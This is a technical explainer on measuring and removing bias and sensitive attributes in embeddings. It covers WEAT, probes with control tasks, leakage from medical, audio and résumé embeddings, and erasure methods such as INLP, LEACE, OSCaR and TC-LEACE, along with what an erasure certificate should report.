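The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) subtracts the association scores of one set of target words from those of another, so the distortion from word frequency should largely cancel if both sets contain equally frequent words. An auditor with access to the corpus can also train an embedding on a shuffled copy and use that embedding's WEAT score as a baseline.

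A third option is to go back to the counts. Valentini and colleagues found no clear frequency effect in

$$\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

which measures how much more likely word $x$ is to appear near female words than near male ones. This is easy to interpret, but it misses associations that pass through synonyms.

WEAT scores are a weak guide to bias in the systems that use an embedding. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared the scores with the bias of finished systems. One type of system worked out whom a pronoun refers to. Its bias was the difference in performance between sentences that match a stereotype, such as a male physician or a female secretary, and sentences that reverse it. Another type detected hate speech. WEAT scores and system bias rose together only in very restricted settings. Often they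 were unrelated, or one fell as the other rose.

Katô and Miyao object that in most of these comparisons WEAT and the system test measured different biases. When they repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the system tests, some measures of system bias now had moderate to high correlations with the embedding scores, but others still had little or none. Differences in word lists therefore explain part of the mismatch, but an auditor who cares about hiring decisions still has to test the hiring program.

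### Testing a probe

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept from embeddings. The classifiers in the X-ray study are examples. Like a direction fitted to a few dozen ratings, a probe can match its own training data by chance, so it needs separate test data.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. If 90% of the people in a dataset are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 90% of the time. Auditors therefore often balance the groups, or compute the accuracy for each group and average the results.

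Even high accuracy on test data can be misleading, because a powerful probe may learn the concept from its labels and use the embedding only to identify each word. For example, most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise "table" from its vector can memorise that "table" is a noun, even if nothing in the embedding groups nouns together.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise by giving each word a random tag. Every occurrence of "table" might have the tag for adverbs, for instance. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang tested the method with 45 tags and vectors from the first layer of ELMo.

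| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but far better at memorising random ones. Making it smaller reduced the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably reduce memorising.

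Controls can also change a conclusion about the embedding. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

### Whether to prefer simple probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a concept $T$ and a representation $R$, meaning how much $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

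$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the embedding, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average error, both in bits. For two groups of equal size, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If a linear probe has an error of 0.6 bits, the embedding contains at least 0.4 bits about the concept. If a neural network has an error of 0.3 bits, the bound rises to 0.7 bits. The probe with the lowest error therefore gives the most accurate estimate, and this definition does not distinguish between learning a task and finding it in the embedding.

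But Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence of this definition. A language model almost never gives two sentences exactly the same vectors, so in theory its vectors contain all the information in the sentence. The amount of information therefore can't show what the model has achieved. Ease of extraction matters instead, but it still has no agreed definition.

Auditors should choose a probe based on the claim they are testing. An auditor concerned about privacy needs the strongest available probe, because an attacker can use one too. A simple probe with a control task gives better evidence for the claim that the embedding itself arranges words by part of speech.

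*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem with control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective probe tested. The paper argues that success on the control doesn't come from the probe alone, because a random tag depends on the word and the embedding contains the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest description of the labels given the embeddings, which also counts the effort needed to extract the labels.

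Control tasks remain the standard check on probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents them as the baseline. Researchers now also adapt them to test other possible explanations for a result. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes could have scored well just by detecting a vector's position in the chain of reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. Similarly, someone predicting patients' race could shuffle the labels within each hospital to check that the probe isn't just recognising hospitals.

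### What leaks about patients, speakers and applicants

Companies may restrict access to a document but still share its embedding, assuming that the numbers can't be used to learn what the document says. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on hospital records. They gave each patient's notes to the language model Llama 3.1 8B to summarise, and took two vectors from it. One was the model's internal vector for the last token before the summary. The other was the average of the internal vectors for all tokens, which resembles the embeddings in many search systems.

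Researchers trained probes to predict the race in the patient's record. The records fell into five groups of equal size, with 20,000 for training and 2,500 for testing, and no patient was in both sets. They ran a further test on recorded gender.

| Attribute | Guessing | Last-token vector | Average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.20 | about 0.23 | about 0.32 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.769 | 0.997 |

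An accuracy of 0.32 is too low to identify one patient's race with any confidence, but it is well above chance. Gender can be recovered almost perfectly from the average vector, probably because clinicians usually refer to the patient as "he" or "she" in their notes.

For comparison, a simple classifier that counted words in the hospital's summaries predicted race with an accuracy of 0.328. Liu and colleagues suggest that it uses details such as other illnesses, medication and social history. The average vector therefore seems to reveal about as much about race as a written summary does, and should have similar protection.

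Audio embeddings can also reveal a speaker's identity and gender. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested four models designed to recognise sounds such as alarms and breaking glass. Given one two-second clip of each of five people, a probe identified the speaker of new clips with an accuracy of 0.43 to 0.72, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Accuracy for gender ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

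The gender result is weaker than it looks. Chhaglani acknowledges that clips of the same speaker could appear in both the training and the test data, so the probe might only have learned to recognise five voices. Two of the speakers were women, and a control task could retrain the probe with each of the nine other possible pairs labelled as the women instead. If the probe did equally well with those false labels, its success with the real ones would not be evidence that the embedding encodes gender.

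When columns are named, an auditor can also see which ones reveal an attribute. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, each combined with 40 invented names. They then removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and represented each résumé by its weighted word counts. A linear classifier still recovered the gender of the deleted name, with accuracies of 0.825 for ChatGPT's résumés and 0.877 for Gemini's.

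The weights showed which words made gender recoverable. In all 30 runs, the weight for "Fachkraft", a neutral term for a specialist, indicated a woman. ChatGPT used "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau" more often for men, and the difference remained after both were replaced with a single neutral form. With an embedding, the auditor would have learned only that gender was recoverable. Leininger and colleagues add that these differences don't prove discrimination, which depends on how an employer's screening system uses the words.

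### Recovering the text itself

An attacker may be able to recover much of the original text and a few attributes from an embedding. The attacker embeds a large collection of their own texts with the same model, then trains another model to turn the vectors back into text. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which such attacks recovered text or attributes.

An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, which is enough room for a short text, since thirty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 need fewer than 500 bits. This doesn't prove that a given embedding preserves every word, and long documents are harder to recover because the embedding stays the same size. But recovering text from an embedding doesn't require readable dimensions, so their absence offers no protection against this attack.

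### What a negative result shows

If a probe does no better than guessing, the embedding may still encode the concept, because a different probe, or different labels or data, might detect it.

When one probe fails to find an attribute in an embedding, a different probe might find it. In an X-ray study by Sourget and colleagues, a method that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on race, which they call nearly random for most of the models. A neural network scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on the same embeddings.

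Another vector from the same model might reveal an attribute that the tested vector hides. Liu and colleagues trained their language model to hide race in the last-token vector. A linear probe's accuracy on that vector fell to 0.203, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.188 to 0.219, which includes the 0.20 expected from guessing. A linear probe still reached about 0.32 on the average vector, so an auditor who had tested only the last-token vector might have cleared the whole system.

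Small test sets make results less precise. With 100 test patients instead of 2,500, the interval would have extended about 8 points either way, too wide to tell 0.20 from 0.25. Wrong labels also make signals harder to detect. If a probe correctly identifies 60% of people in two equal groups but a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is only 56%.

Results also depend on the population studied. Leininger and colleagues could hardly recover ethnicity from the résumés, with accuracies of 0.500 for ChatGPT and 0.521 for Gemini. They compared only German and Turkish names and used only word counts. They note that embeddings might capture more demographic information.

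An auditor can make a negative result more informative by planting a signal. The auditor adds a small shift to the embeddings of a random half of the people and checks whether the probe can distinguish the two halves. Repeating this with smaller and smaller shifts shows how weak a signal the audit could have detected, at least for signals that take the form of a shift. The report can then give that limit, along with the probe, the sample size and the confidence interval.

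An auditor can prove that an embedding doesn't encode a concept by showing that the input contains no information about it, because processing can't add any. But this is hard to establish for a concept like gender, as the résumés show.

### Concepts nobody thought to test

Probes and WEAT test only for concepts someone has chosen in advance, so they can miss a bias that nobody thought to test for. Dev warns of biases hidden in "unknown dimensions and subspaces". Combining attributes also quickly multiplies the number of groups to test. Two sexes, five racial groups and six age bands make 60 groups, many of them too small to test. Sourget and colleagues tested one attribute at a time and acknowledge that combinations could reveal further problems.

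Testing a longer list of concepts can reveal more of what an embedding encodes. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) used large sentiment lexicons to look for bias in seven popular sets of word vectors, and reported kinds of bias that earlier research had rarely covered. But testing 1,000 concepts unrelated to the embedding at the usual 5% significance threshold produces about 50 false alarms, so any finding needs confirmation on new data.

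Unsupervised methods, which need no labels, can suggest concepts for the list. Sparse autoencoders, for example, revealed the stock sentence in Tulu 3's training data. But these methods favour whatever accounts for the most variance. In the example with 300 dimensions, gender was predictable with 96% accuracy but accounted for only 1% of the variance. An autoencoder could leave gender out and still rebuild the embeddings almost perfectly.

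Auditors can also look for what a system's failed cases have in common. Earlier research had found that models for detecting a collapsed lung do worse on X-rays without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Sourget and colleagues found the same in five of their six models, a pattern that an audit limited to sex, race and age would have missed. The models may partly be detecting the treatment instead of the disease, which would make them least reliable for patients who still need a diagnosis.

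## Removing a concept and showing that it is gone

In a table with named columns, one could delete the gender column, though other columns might still reveal gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which earlier researchers removed names and pronouns from online biographies and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession from the remaining words. The classifier still treated men and women differently, and the size of the difference in each profession correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in that profession. Embeddings have the same problem, and they also have no gender column to delete.

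### Projection

If $g$ is a vector of length 1 along the concept's direction, projection replaces every embedding $x$ with

$$x'=x-(x\cdot g)\,g$$

In the toy embedding after its 45-degree turn, deleting either coordinate failed to hide gender, but subtracting each word's component along the gender direction, $g$ = (−0.71, 0.71), removes it. "King" is (0, 1.41) and its inner product with $g$ is 1, so subtracting $g$ once moves it to (0.71, 0.71). "Queen" is (1.41, 0) and its inner product with $g$ is −1, so adding $g$ once moves it to the same point. "Man" and "woman" both move to (0, 0). The words no longer differ by gender, but the royals are still separate from the commoners.

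Projection guarantees only that every embedding's component along $g$ is zero. Other directions may still encode the concept. After Dev removed a location direction from restaurant embeddings, a classifier still distinguished two cities 83% of the time.

In the six-word example, each male word is one rank above its female counterpart. The first coordinate is rank and the second is gender, so "man" is (1, 1), "woman" (0, −1), "king" (5, 1), "queen" (4, −1), "lord" (2, 1) and "lady" (1, −1). Projecting out the gender axis leaves only rank, which is 1, 5 and 2 for the male words and 0, 4 and 1 for the female words. Classifying words ranked above 1.5 as male and the rest as female is still correct for four of the six.

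### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier can predict the concept. With two groups, each round removes one dimension. In the six-word example, the first round removes gender and the second removes rank, which leaves nothing.

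Real embeddings have enough dimensions for many rounds of removal. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to GloVe vectors, using the 7,500 words nearest each end of the line from "he" to "she" and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions from data worked better than basing them on word pairs such as "woman" and "man". Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but only to 80.7% after removing ten directions based on such pairs.

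However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. A kernel SVM, also a non-linear classifier, did no better than chance on the same vectors. An auditor who tried only the SVM would have wrongly concluded that gender was gone.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting an embedding's group if and only if every group has the same mean embedding.

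A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, so a group's average score is the score of its mean embedding. If the groups' means are equal, so are their average scores. Training losses such as cross-entropy are convex, so spreading scores out around their average can never lower the average loss. A constant guess that gives every embedding the average score therefore does at least as well as the classifier. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference gives a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess.

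With two groups, projecting out the difference between their means makes the means equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that this single projection kept linear classifiers from telling the groups apart about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed words' nearest neighbours less. INLP needs more rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the mean difference.

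LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the means while moving the embeddings as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two groups with a mean difference $\delta$, an overall mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Like projection, LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ from each vector, but the multiple depends on the vector's position along another direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. In the six-word example, $\delta$ is (1, 2) and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ lies along the gender axis, so LEACE subtracts (0.5, 1) from each male word and adds it to each female one. "Man" and "woman" both move to (0.5, 0), "lord" and "lady" to (1.5, 0), and "king" and "queen" to (4.5, 0). The distance between "man" and "king" is still 4, whereas projecting along the mean difference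 would shrink it to 3.58.

The difference in the number of dimensions removed is much larger when there are many groups. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 and still left some of that information in place.

### Equal means and a non-linear classifier

Suppose four men have embeddings at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and four women have embeddings at (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But every man's embedding has length 1 and every woman's has length 3, so a cut-off at length 2 classifies everyone correctly.

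Even a straight line can classify people here with 75% accuracy. The rule that labels people as women when their coordinates add up to more than 2 gets all four men and two of the four women right. The theorem allows this because it is about average loss, not accuracy. Standard training would not find this line, because the other two women are far on the wrong side of it and the loss penalises that heavily. An attacker who searched directly for an accurate line could find it.

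Researchers have also tried to block non-linear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that earlier kernel methods compute a longer list of non-linear features and erase the concept linearly from them, so they protect only against classifiers that are linear in those features. Obliviator instead trains a network to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the embedding and the concept are independent. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, the best earlier method left classifiers 12 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought the classifiers they tested down to about chance.

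Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept's value separately, so the code doesn't have to contain it. A penalty discourages the code from retaining any trace of the concept. They prove that the code retains everything except the concept if the reconstruction is perfect, the code is independent of the concept, and the rest of the information was already independent of the concept. Training doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. In tests on biographies, they kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy near chance, at 56%. The better version of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61%.

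Researchers disagree about how much erasure methods can guarantee. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees perfect erasure if the embeddings take only finitely many values and one can estimate how often each occurs. These conditions are hard to meet for vectors with hundreds of continuous coordinates. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every non-linear attacker without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce encryption, but the example shows why failed attacks can't prove that a concept is gone.

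### OSCaR

Projection removes gender from "grandmother" as thoroughly as from "engineer". Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, measured this loss with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the model gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After projection, it gave 16%.

An alternative, OSCaR, separates two concepts without deleting either. Given a gender direction and an occupation direction, it keeps one fixed and turns the other until the two are at right angles. Other words turn by a smaller amount that depends on their position. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, a word that lies along the moving direction turns by 30 degrees, and a word halfway between the two turns by 15. The rotation happens in the plane of the two directions, so the other 298 dimensions of a 300-dimensional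 embedding don't change. The length of every vector also stays the same.

The table compares the methods on GloVe vectors. The association score is the WEAT score for gender and occupation. The neutral answers are for pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. The valid inferences are ones such as "a lady is a woman".

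| Method | Association score | Neutral answers | Valid inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.768 | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Projection | 0.618 | 39.7% | 86.5% |
| INLP | 0.495 | 53.9% | 79.3% |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 41.4% | 91.1% |

OSCaR keeps more valid inferences than projection and removes slightly more bias. INLP removes the most bias by the sentence test but also loses the most valid information. OSCaR's association score is very low partly because the method is designed to target occupations. On associations with mathematics and the arts, it does about as well as projection. The "matriarch" example is extreme, since most valid inferences survive projection.

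Gender can still be recovered after OSCaR. Different angles in the plane of the two concept directions stay different after the rotation, so anyone who knows those directions can reverse it. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as wholes but leaves other ways to find associations between them. OSCaR may suit a developer who wants fewer stereotyped conclusions, but it does not protect privacy.

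### Lipstick on a pig

The best-known evidence that erasure can be superficial comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which tested two embeddings that others had debiased. One was the word2vec embedding in which Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected the gender direction out of every word not gendered by definition. The other was GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to gather gender in the last coordinate so that users can delete it, much like a named column.

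Gonen and Goldberg excluded words such as "mother" and "queen". They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning of the remaining words, measured along the line from "he" to "she" in the original embedding. An algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors of these words into two clusters without labels. In a second test, they trained a kernel SVM on 1,000 gender-leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows how often the clusters or the classifier matched a word's original leaning.

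| Test | word2vec | word2vec, debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Debiasing had moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between words, so words that shared a stereotype stay close together.

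The tests use only strongly gendered words, some of which also differ in topic. The most female-leaning words include "petite" and "bra", and the most male-leaning include "rookie" and "training camp", so the clusters may partly separate clothing from sport. This hardly weakens the conclusion, because a classifier that screens résumés could use the same differences. Gonen and Goldberg consider such use a more likely route to discrimination than a word's closeness to "he" or "she".

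INLP passes the clustering test, with the overlap between the clusters and gender falling from 100% to 0.31% after 35 rounds. But the share of male-leaning words among a profession's neighbours still correlated with the profession's original gender leaning at 0.734, down from 0.852.

### What remains once the diagnosis is known

An erasure can also look complete across a whole population but fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be unrecoverable across all biographies but recoverable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this can be when hospitals share embeddings instead of images.

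In their scenario, a hospital shares X-ray embeddings from a foundation model (a large model trained for reuse on many tasks) so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide whether an image shows a chest tube, because a tube would reveal past treatment. Their data were 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The two properties are strongly linked, since 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

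They used LEACE to erase the tube concept from the embeddings, which then passed two common audits. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, an attacker with only the embeddings detected tubes with an AUC of 0.804. The diagnosis alone would have given 0.886, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing more than the diagnosis does.

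He and colleagues then gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only images with the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis couldn't help. The attacker still scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure.

Equalising the overall means doesn't prevent this. Suppose a score averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and images without one average 0.11. Lowering every score in the tube group by 0.77 equalises these averages, but collapsed lungs with a tube now average 0.23, while those without one still average 1. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore use the score to infer whether there is a tube. The score is also worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a tube.

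He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are associated. An embedding then can't have the same mean for every attribute value, both overall and within each task label, while its means differ between task labels. Even if the embedding is fully independent of the attribute, someone who knows the task label can still learn something about the attribute from it, as long as the embedding is informative about the task.

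Their remedy, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. It removes at most two directions. It applies the same formula to every image, so the hospital can use it without knowing a new patient's diagnosis.

| AUC on new patients | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
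| Tube given the diagnosis, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube given the diagnosis, strongest attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE restores most of the accuracy that linear users lost with LEACE, but it hides the tube no better. It doesn't stop non-linear attackers, and even the linear attack stays above chance on new patients. Few images show a tube without a collapsed lung, so He and colleagues had only about 100 to estimate one of the two directions.

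They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers who knew one attribute could still detect the other with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model. TC-LEACE's advantage for linear users appeared only when the two attributes were strongly associated, and was not statistically significant across all pairs.

TC-LEACE is designed to leave in place any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis. That makes sense for privacy if the recipients are entitled to know the diagnosis. But in a hiring audit, the link between gender and occupation may be what needs to be removed, and TC-LEACE would preserve it.

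### Correlated concepts and relearning

Erasing one concept from embeddings tends to remove more information about another when the two are closely linked. Ravfogel and colleagues removed race from embeddings of tweets and then predicted sentiment. When both racial groups had equal shares of happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

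The damage also depends on the embedding. Using profession labels to guide the erasure, Akbari and colleagues erased gender from DeepSeek's embeddings of biographies with only a mild loss in profession accuracy. They infer that the losses were larger with other models because of how those models entangle gender and profession, and that such losses are not inevitable.

Retraining a downstream model can also undo part of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict professions and measured the gap between its success rates for men and women. LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two points. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. The mean embeddings for men and women were still equal overall, but they could differ within a profession, and the retrained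 classifier may have used those differences.

Models with more layers have more chances to recover a removed concept. Dev and colleagues removed the gender direction from the input word vectors of RoBERTa, a transformer, and then trained the whole model further. It got 99.7% of the valid gender inferences right, compared with 98.4% without the removal. The later layers had either kept the information or relearned it from context. A system that receives other inputs, such as a first name or a list of hobbies, can recover the concept from those without using the erased embedding.

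### What an erasure certificate should state

"We removed gender from the embeddings" could describe any of these methods. A useful certificate would say which guarantee applies, to which data, and what the strongest attacks still recovered. The X-ray study contains nearly everything needed for one:

| Item | Entry for the X-rays |
|---|---|
| Concept and labels | Chest tube, as marked on the images by experts |
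| Embedding and method | RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays, with LEACE |
| Guarantee | Equal means with and without a tube, on the images used to fit LEACE |
| Strongest attack on new patients | AUC of 0.804 |
| The same, given the diagnosis | 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797 |
| Diagnosis alone | 0.886 |
| Cost | Linear detection of collapsed lungs falls from 0.907 to 0.731 |
| Limits | One hospital; 34 images per test set with a tube but no collapsed lung |

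The table omits the linear probe's score of exactly 0.5 because that score follows from the formula and doesn't measure how well the erasure works on new patients. The attacks should include non-linear ones trained on erased embeddings with known labels, because a real attacker may have such embeddings. The entry given the diagnosis should use whatever labels the recipients will have.

Simai and colleagues warn that erasing a concept does not guarantee fairness, so a certificate for a hiring program would also need the program's error rates for each group, measured after its final training. The certificate should also give the exact version of the embedding model, because retraining the model can move the concept to different directions, and the old formula would then remove the wrong ones.
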